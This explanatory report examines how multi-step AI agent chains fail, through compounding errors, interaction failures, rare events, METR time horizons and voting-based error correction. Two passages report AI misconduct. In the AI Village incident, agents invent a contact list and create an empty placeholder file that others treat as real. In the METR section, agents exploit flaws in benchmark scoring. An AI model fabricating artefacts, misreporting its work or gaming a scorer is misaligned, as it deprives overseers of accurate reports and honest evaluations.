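# How chains of AI agent actions fail: compounding errors, interaction failures and rare events

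## Chains of agent actions and how they fail

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions through other software. A language model is a program that has learned to continue a text by training on very large amounts of it. On its own it only produces text, but an agent can also search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and many of these jobs take dozens or hundreds of actions. Most actions depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil much of the work that follows, sometimes without anyone noticing. When several agents share a job, or when people and other automated systems take part, failures also occur that no single mistake caused.

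### Agents, steps and hand-offs

Engineers argued for years over the meaning of "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any program the model can call, such as a calculator, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing. The model writes what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into an action and returns the outcome as new text, and the model plans again. The loop stops when the agent reaches its goal or hits a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

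A step is one pass through this loop, or one comparable unit of work. A chain is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the result of earlier ones, whether one agent or several carry it out. A workflow can also be a chain, even without an agent. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. For example, one model call might write an outline, a small program might check that the outline meets certain criteria, and another model call might write a document from it. A programmer can list every path through such a workflow before it runs, whereas an agent chooses its path as it goes, which makes it more flexible and harder to test.

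An agent's errors also have more direct consequences than a chatbot's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. An agent that gets a payment wrong may have already sent the money by the time anyone checks, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

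Large tasks usually need decomposition, which means splitting a task into sub-tasks, doing these separately and joining the results. Often a coordinating agent (developers say "orchestrator") splits the task, gives each sub-task to a worker agent and assembles the results. The workers generally see only their own part. Decomposition can protect against errors, since several agents can do the same sub-task and vote on the answer, but it also creates hand-offs, the points where one agent, program or person passes its result to the next.

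Information goes missing when one agent hands a task to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in an ordinary sentence, which is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with a field for each item, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in.

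Elaborate teams of agents were still uncommon in ordinary businesses in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, had not yet seen any organisation deliberately connect different agents across business functions. But coding tools were already launching worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Elsewhere, agents working for different employees interacted mostly by accident, through shared documents and calendars.

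### An invoice team

Office paperwork is one of the more likely places for such teams to spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists invoice processing among the uses of agents. An imaginary furniture importer in Dublin keeps its books in euros and receives 400 invoices a week from several countries. A reading agent extracts the supplier, amount, currency and bank account from each invoice. A conversion agent converts the amount to euros. A ledger agent records the debt and issues a payment order, and a payment agent sends the money. A coordinating agent moves each invoice along and handles exceptions. An accountant must approve any payment above €10,000.

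Suppose the reading agent drops a digit from a supplier's account number. The bank's software rejects the payment with an error message because the number is too short. The coordinating agent sends the invoice back to the reading agent, which reads it correctly this time, and the payment goes through within seconds.

An invoice arrives from Gothenburg for 82,500 kronor. It gives the currency only as "kr", an abbreviation that Sweden, Denmark and Norway all use, and the reading agent records Danish kroner. At 11 Swedish kronor to the euro, the importer owes €7,500. The conversion agent does the arithmetic correctly but uses the Danish rate of 7.5 to the euro, so it gets €11,000. The ledger agent enters that amount and issues a payment order for it. No software flags the payment, because €11,000 is an ordinary sum for a shipment of chairs. This is a silent failure, one that produces no error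 signal, so each later step uses the wrong result as if it were correct.

An error can do more damage as it passes from one agent to the next. In a hypothetical supply-chain example from Reid and colleagues (2025), a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A second agent then buys materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. Engineers call this a cascade, a failure in which one fault sets off others in connected parts. Reid and colleagues argue that a person might have questioned the figure, whereas language-model agents typically accept what they receive.

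A similar failure happened in practice in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as evidence that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. This was a single low-stakes incident involving agents that have since been superseded, but it shows how a shared file can spread an error even when no agent sends a message about it.

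In the Dublin example, the €11,000 payment is over the limit and goes to the accountant. Her screen shows the supplier, the invoice number, the amount and a note that the ledger and the payment order agree. They agree because both come from the same misreading. She would have to open the original invoice to find the mistake, but this is her ninetieth request of the afternoon, and she approves it. Cases like hers involve two well-studied mechanisms. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and fatigue turns repeated approvals into a reflex. Her approval also makes the error harder to find, because anyone who looks at the payment later will see that a person checked it.

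The importer's other loss happens without any misreading. An invoice for €6,000 is due on a Sunday. The payment agent sends the money on Friday evening, but the bank won't confirm the transfer until Monday. To avoid late fees, the ledger agent has an instruction to issue a new payment order on the due date for any invoice that the accounts still show as unpaid. On Sunday this invoice still shows as unpaid, so the ledger agent issues a new order. The payment agent has an instruction to pay every valid order once. The new order is valid and has its own number, so the agent pays it, and the supplier receives €12,000. Each payment is below the accountant's limit, so she never sees either.

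Both agents followed their instructions, and a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. This is an interaction failure, a harmful outcome caused by how parts affect one another, even if each part works as its designers intended. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In their example, a retailer's agents learn that old game consoles are about to become popular. One agent orders a huge stock while another raises prices by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as the new prices have driven buyers away.

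So the importer's troubles have three sources. The currency mistake is an error along a chain, with a first wrong step that an investigator could find and correct. The double payment comes from machines acting on machines, and an investigator would find no faulty step in the logs. The approval comes from people acting with machines. The accountant's check was limited by the information on her screen and the time she had to look at it. One incident can have more than one source, as the Gothenburg invoice did, but it is still useful to separate them because the remedies differ. A more accurate reading agent would have prevented the currency mistake but not the double payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes part of the same distinction, placing the failures of agents in one category and miscoordination and conflict in multi-agent systems in another.

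### Rare failures and the long tail

Most of the importer's 400 weekly invoices are routine, and a decent system will handle them. Problems arise mostly in the others. One supplier bills in two currencies on the same page, another sends a credit note that looks like an invoice, and a third changes its name and bank in the same week. The long tail is the large set of situations like these, which are individually rare but together account for a substantial share of failures.

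Some invented numbers show why rare cases are hard to test for. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of odd invoice, each turning up once in a million invoices. Any one kind is negligible, but together they make up one invoice in 200. A test on 1,000 invoices would include about five odd ones and leave nearly all of the 5,000 kinds untried. The system could pass with an excellent average score and still have thousands of untested ways to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses well-known agent failures to show how large this gap between average benchmark scores and dependable operation can be.

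Rare failures matter more when agents handle more work. If one invoice in 100,000 leads to a wrong payment, the importer, with some 20,000 invoices a year, will see one about every five years and may reasonably accept that. A payment company that runs the same agents on ten million invoices a year will see about 100 a year. These failures may also cluster. Companies run many copies of one agent, all with the same design flaws, so a new invoice format from one large supplier could trigger a flaw in every copy on the same morning. A low average failure rate is also not very reassuring when a single failure can do serious harm.

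### Chains, batches and the time horizon

A long chain of actions is different from a large number of separate runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the evaluation group publishes its measurements of AI agents, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Many people, or many copies of an agent, could work on them side by side. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

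The thousand problems are a batch. If an agent gets 99% of them right, about ten answers are wrong and the other 990 are unaffected. In a chain of a thousand steps with the same error rate, any one of the ten errors might ruin the final result unless something catches it first. The importer has both kinds of work. Each invoice is a short chain, and the week's 400 invoices are mostly a batch, because misreading one doesn't affect the rest. But the invoices share a ledger and a table of exchange rates. If an agent writes a wrong rate into that table, every later invoice in that currency uses it, and the batch becomes more like a chain. Whether work is a batch therefore depends on what the jobs share, which designers can overlook.

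An agent's time horizon is the usual measure of how demanding a task it can manage. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, such as 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

### Three views of the problem

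Researchers disagree about where the main danger lies. One view is that long tasks fail even when single steps rarely do, because the chance of a flawless run is the product of each step's chance of success. A more optimistic view is that better models and error correction can make long chains reliable, since agents can repair their mistakes, much as the importer's system recovered the missing digit. A third view, from the study of industrial accidents, is that accidents arise from interactions between parts that are each working, above all under tight coupling, where parts affect each other quickly and leave little time to intervene. These views differ on seven questions. Does the risk of failure rise, fall or stay level during a task? Do agents and their checkers notice errors, or do they tend to go wrong on the same cases? Do results from tidy test tasks hold in complex environments? Does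 dividing work among agents remove errors or add them? What happens when automated systems act on one another? Do people in the loop catch failures or contribute new ones? Can anyone measure or predict rare failures before they happen?

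## The view that errors multiply along a chain

A long task usually succeeds only if many things all go right. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right does very well in a test of single steps, but it will finish a job of 100 steps, each building on the last, without an error only about a third of the time. People who hold this view attribute such failures to arithmetic rather than to a badly made model, so they expect even a much better model to fail once the job is long enough.

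### The product rule

Suppose the Dublin importer asks an agent to prepare its annual accounts in 100 steps, and a mistake in any step makes the accounts wrong. Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that the agent does a step correctly, given that it did the earlier ones correctly. The agent gets the first step right in a fraction p of its attempts and the second right in a fraction p of those, so it gets both right with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p again, so the probability that n steps all succeed is p^n. If some steps are harder than others, each has its own rate, and the probability of a flawless run is the product of these rates.

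| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The figure of 37% appears twice because in both cases the agent makes one error per run on average. For small error rates, p^n is close to e^(−n(1−p)), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of success depends only on the average number of errors per run. An agent with a 99% per-step success rate has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of finishing about 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. But to finish 1,000 steps correctly 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

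### Rockets and Lusser's law

Missile engineers faced this problem. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. If the armed forces would accept one failure in 20, a missile with 50 components needed each component to fail only once in 1,000 uses.

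Germany's V-2 rocket, with about 30,000 parts, showed how hard this was. Only two of the first 18 rockets worked. Engineers made some 62,000 changes during production, and in combat the rocket reached a reliability of 75 or 80%. When American teams fired 68 captured V-2s after the war, 36 failed, and the teams found the cause of only six failures. Carhart thought this lack of information was one reason missile reliability improved so slowly.

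Engineers often call the product rule Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser, but he may not deserve the credit. In the usual story, told by Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the V-1 flying bomb team called in Lusser, "a mathematician", after its first ten missiles failed, and he quickly derived the rule. But according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection*, he was an aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 itself, and he developed the law in Huntsville, where he arrived in 1953. Carhart had already used the same calculation by then, without mentioning Lusser.

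The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead credits the theory to Eric Pieruschka and places it in the wartime V-1 programme. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) reports that Lusser's law probably drew on Pieruschka's earlier work. *History of Risk Assessment* (Rausand and Haugen) credits the two men jointly. All of these are later accounts. Pieruschka probably applied the formula to missiles first, though it is named after Lusser. People had already been multiplying probabilities for centuries, so neither man discovered the underlying mathematics.

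Lusser also showed how the rule can mislead. In The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, the journalist Reid Collins recalls a mid-1950s interview in which Lusser said that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. Astronauts landed there in July 1969. Jones explains that calculations for the Apollo programme used cautious failure rates for the components, which made the probability of success wrongly appear tiny. NASA then paid less attention to such calculations. The multiplication was correct, but small errors in the rates for single parts also multiply, so a forecast for a long chain can be far off.

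### What happens after the first mistake

The product rule covers a chain only up to its first mistake. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, also covers what happens afterwards. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tested their methods on a racing game. In such a game, an expert driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. A small steering error takes the learner towards the edge, where it has little to copy and is more likely to make another error.

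Let ε be the average probability of a mistake per step in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. In a batch of T separate jobs, the learner makes Tε mistakes on average. In a chain, every step after the first mistake is also wrong in the worst case. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. If each step carries the same small risk ε, the expected number of bad steps is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about half of T²ε. If the risk is concentrated at the start, the total can reach T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound for this kind of training.

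With an error rate of one in 1,000, spread evenly, 100 separate jobs contain 0.1 mistakes on average, while a chain of 100 steps can contain about five. For 200 jobs or steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 19. The extra mistakes make no difference to a job that a single mistake ruins. They matter when partly correct work still has value, or when the agent has a chance to repair its work, because an agent that has gone wrong is in the situations for which its training prepared it least.

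Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a training method called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reaches. The method adds these corrections to the training data, trains the learner again and repeats the process, so the learner sees examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If ε now stands for the error rate on the learner's own path, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

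If the expert can steer back onto the track within a few moments, u stays small however long the race lasts, and the cost grows in proportion to T. But if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T. Expert correction therefore helps most when mistakes can be reversed.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner without such corrections can often avoid the square law, which researchers had long thought unavoidable in that setting. They studied learners trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Developers also use this loss to train language models.

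The proof covers an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that applies one rule at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each. Training limits the probability that the learner ever leaves the expert's path, and this limit doesn't grow with the length of the task, T. Leaving the path adds at most T to the learner's shortfall relative to the expert, so the expected shortfall grows only in proportion to T. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow as the tasks got longer. Simplified tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

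The square law can still hold when the expert's choices vary at random, unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner can match the expert exactly, which may not be true of real models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that ordinary training can then amplify a model's errors as sequences get longer. Better algorithms can reduce this amplification, but no efficient algorithm can reduce it beyond a certain limit. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) points out that the amplification can occur even if the model never encounters unfamiliar situations, so it is a different problem from the car at the edge of the track.

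### LeCun's argument about generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the product rule to this process. Only a tiny fraction of the token sequences a model could write are correct answers, and LeCun supposed that each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside that set for good. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is one in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem was built into this way of generating text and that only a major redesign would solve it.

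The usual reply is that a wrong token need not make the final answer wrong. A model that writes that 17 × 24 is 398 can correct it to 408 in the next line.

This reply shows that e is ambiguous. LeCun's formula works if e is the probability of a token after which no correct ending is possible. But that probability is tiny, because a model that can keep writing can nearly always take back what it wrote. If e is the probability of any token that a careful writer would have avoided, it is much larger, but then (1 − e)^n is the probability of a text without slips, not of a correct answer. The risk also varies from token to token. The model is almost certain to get the second half of a familiar name right, while its choice of method for a proof may determine everything that follows.

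The work on imitation learning partly supports the reply. Foster and colleagues show that training on single predictions doesn't by itself make errors compound. This finding is less reassuring for agents that act, because some actions can't be undone. The importer's payment agent can write that it used the wrong exchange rate, but that doesn't bring the money back. A model also can't correct a mistake it doesn't notice.

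### Ord's half-life model

Using the product rule requires a count of steps, but few real tasks have a defined number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring task length in time. The data came from METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured how long people needed to complete them.

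Ord's model has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the probability that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of a task, measured in human working time. With a constant rate, the probability of success declines exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay. Each agent has a half-life h, equal to its 50% time horizon, and completes a task of length t with probability (1/2)^(t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks.

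This explains why an agent that can manage a day's work can't necessarily manage two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model doesn't require steps of equal size, because an hour of work carries the same risk whether we divide it into six steps or sixty.

The time horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. The table applies this formula to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The last column gives Ord's rounded estimates of how long after the 50% horizon each horizon reaches the same length, if horizons double every seven months.

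| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | 6 years |

METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the table's 19 minutes given the noise in the data. The other rows are extrapolations. If they are roughly right, an agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time is dependable only for tasks of under a minute, and a business that needs 99% reliability will wait years longer than the headline figures suggest.

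METR's researchers fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to each agent's results. Ord's curve has only one and seemed to fit about as well overall, though it fit some agents better and others worse. Ord presented the fit as suggestive, called for a formal statistical test and left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

People fit the pattern less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the group also mixed people of different ability, and a mixed group's success rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, even if each member's rate is constant.

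One of Ord's conclusions doesn't depend on a constant hazard rate. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) shows that if an agent's horizons double at every success rate, its hazard rate must have halved at every point in the task.

### The assumptions behind the multiplication

The Research Triangle Institute's *Practical Reliability*, a guide written for NASA, lists several assumptions that engineers often left unstated in forecasts of this kind. For example, they treated each part as either good or bad, freely assumed that parts failed independently, and left out the people who operated the equipment. In its simplest form, the view that errors multiply needs four assumptions.

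The first is that every step is necessary. Carhart gave the example of a guidance system that works 75% of the time. If a missile carries two and either can steer it, both fail only one time in 16, and reliability rises to 94%. An agent that can find a price in either of two databases has the same advantage.

The product rule also requires errors to be independent if p comes from testing steps separately. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on average, but only because it gets every step wrong in one task out of 100. It will complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, not the 37% in the table. Errors that cluster like this make the product rule too pessimistic. They also make backups less useful, because two similar systems may fail on the same task.

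A third assumption is that the error rate stays constant. The general product rule allows each step its own rate, but p^n and the half-life model don't. If the rate changes during a task, results from short tasks predict results from long ones poorly. Ord revised this part of the model in 2026.

The final assumption is that nobody repairs errors. This is realistic for silent failures such as the misread Swedish invoice, but not for the missing digit in the account number. Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

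## The view that better models and error correction can make long chains reliable

People who expect long chains to become reliable accept that a chain's chance of success is the product of its steps' success rates, but they think those rates can rise. Developers can train models that make fewer mistakes per step, or build systems that remove mistakes before the next step uses them. METR's measurements of AI agents are the main evidence that models are making fewer mistakes. The clearest demonstration of error correction is MAKER, a system that in 2025 used a small language model to carry out more than a million dependent steps without an error.

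### What a small gain per step buys

Under the product rule, a chain of n steps, each with success probability p, has a p^n chance of running without error. That chance falls to 50% when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.693 (which is −ln(0.5)) divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

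| Per-step success rate | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 98% | 20 | 34 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete at a given overall success rate. Successive models can therefore seem to have stopped improving on single-step tests while the tasks they can finish keep getting longer.

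Repairing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but finds and fixes nine in ten of these errors before they do harm. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the agent has an even chance of finishing 693 steps, although its individual actions are no more accurate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, thought that both kinds of improvement had contributed to longer horizons. They listed better reasoning and tool use, as well as greater reliability and self-awareness during a task.

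All of this treats p as fixed for the whole run, an assumption that Sinha and colleagues have tested in experiments.

### METR's time-horizon trend

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. The agent then attempts each task six times. Agents sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so reviewers look for such runs and correct their scores. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

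The people METR hires know little about a project before they start. As METR points out, a two-hour task in its collection is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from that release. The last row is a figure that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reported in March 2026.

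| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The technology journalist Faisal (2026) repeats the main figures from the news site The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline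 measure is the 50% horizon, so "can finish" probably means about half the time. The models did less well on open-ended tasks that require judgement.

This is faster than the trend METR first reported, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It is also faster than informed forecasters expected. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of anything above 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half her median. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of the range she had thought likely.

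Faster doubling also shortens Ord's estimates of how long users must wait for reliability, which assumed a doubling every seven months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the half-life model implies that the 99% horizon would reach the length of the current 50% horizon in just under two years instead of four, and the 99.9% horizon would do so in just under three years instead of about six. Even so, under the same model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 35 minutes.

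### How firm the figures are

The speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That kind of error wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that would distort the trend as well. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable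 people, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are. Outsiders can't test for this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed this change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

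The measurement is weakest for long tasks, and estimates for the best models now depend on them. In January 2026 only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. That month, a note on the limits of the method (METR, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. The model's estimated horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The added tasks narrowed that interval a week later, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved so many of the tasks that its interval extended to 66 hours. Cotra wrote of its 12-hour estimate, "I don’t take the specific number literally". In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new collection are estimates, so "about a working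 week" is a rough figure.

An hour of human work isn't a constant unit of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's assumption holds fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range. The best models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks can't explain their recent progress.

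The 50% in a 50% time horizon is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns a failed task will therefore often see it fail again. This pattern also fits poorly with a constant hazard rate, under which all tasks of the same length are equally risky. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts about a third. If the ratio they found still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week has an 80% horizon of about one working day.

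METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at high reliability to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but businesses that need an agent to be right 99% of the time have no direct measurement to rely on.

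### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers can also make a system more reliable without improving its parts by adding spares, as in Carhart's missile with a spare guidance system. A single spare helps only if something can tell which of the two has failed. When failures are silent, a system needs at least three copies and a vote among them.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in lectures he published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Suppose three copies of a machine do the same yes-or-no calculation, each is wrong with probability q, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three copies are wrong, which happens with probability 3q² − 2q³. If q is 5%, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

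Von Neumann's calculation also allows for failures in the device that counts the votes. If the device reverses the result 1% of the time, its output is wrong about 1.7% of the time. If three such outputs feed another round of voting, and this repeats down a long chain, the error rate falls to about 1.1% in the next round and then settles just above 1%, however long the chain is. Without voting, a chain of 100 parts that each fail 1% of the time would contain an error in 63% of runs.

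If the voting devices fail more than one time in six, the signal approaches randomness however many rounds of voting there are. Below that threshold, a designer can make the whole system's error rate as low as necessary by using more copies. Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and the chance that a whole bundle gives the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of wires. His scheme needed thousands of wires per bundle, which made it impractical at the time. It also depended on the copies failing independently.

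### MAKER

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They point out that computer memory and communication networks constantly lose or flip bits, but that error correction lets people treat these systems as if they were error-free.

They tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

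MAKER starts by splitting the task as finely as possible, with one agent for each move. Each agent is a fresh call to the model. It receives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent returns its move and the resulting positions, which go to the next agent. Agents see only the most recent move, so a long record of earlier ones can't confuse them.

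MAKER then settles each move by a vote. It gives the model the same question several times and counts the answers that match in both the move and the new positions. It stops as soon as one answer is k votes ahead of every other, so an easy move needs only k votes, while a contested one needs more.

Before counting answers, MAKER also discards any that exceed 750 tokens or break the formatting rules, and prompts the model again. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had noticed that when a model's reasoning went wrong, its answers tended to be rambling and badly formatted. Many developers instead write software to repair badly formatted answers.

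### Why a small lead is enough

Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance that voting picks the right move using a simplified model, in which each vote goes to the right move with probability p and otherwise to a single wrong move. This is the worst case, because several wrong moves would split the remaining votes.

Take k = 3, and a race in which the votes are right, wrong, right, right, right. The right answer wins, and this sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first race is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))³. The same factor applies to every such pair, since the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For any lead k, the odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and its probability of winning is

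P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

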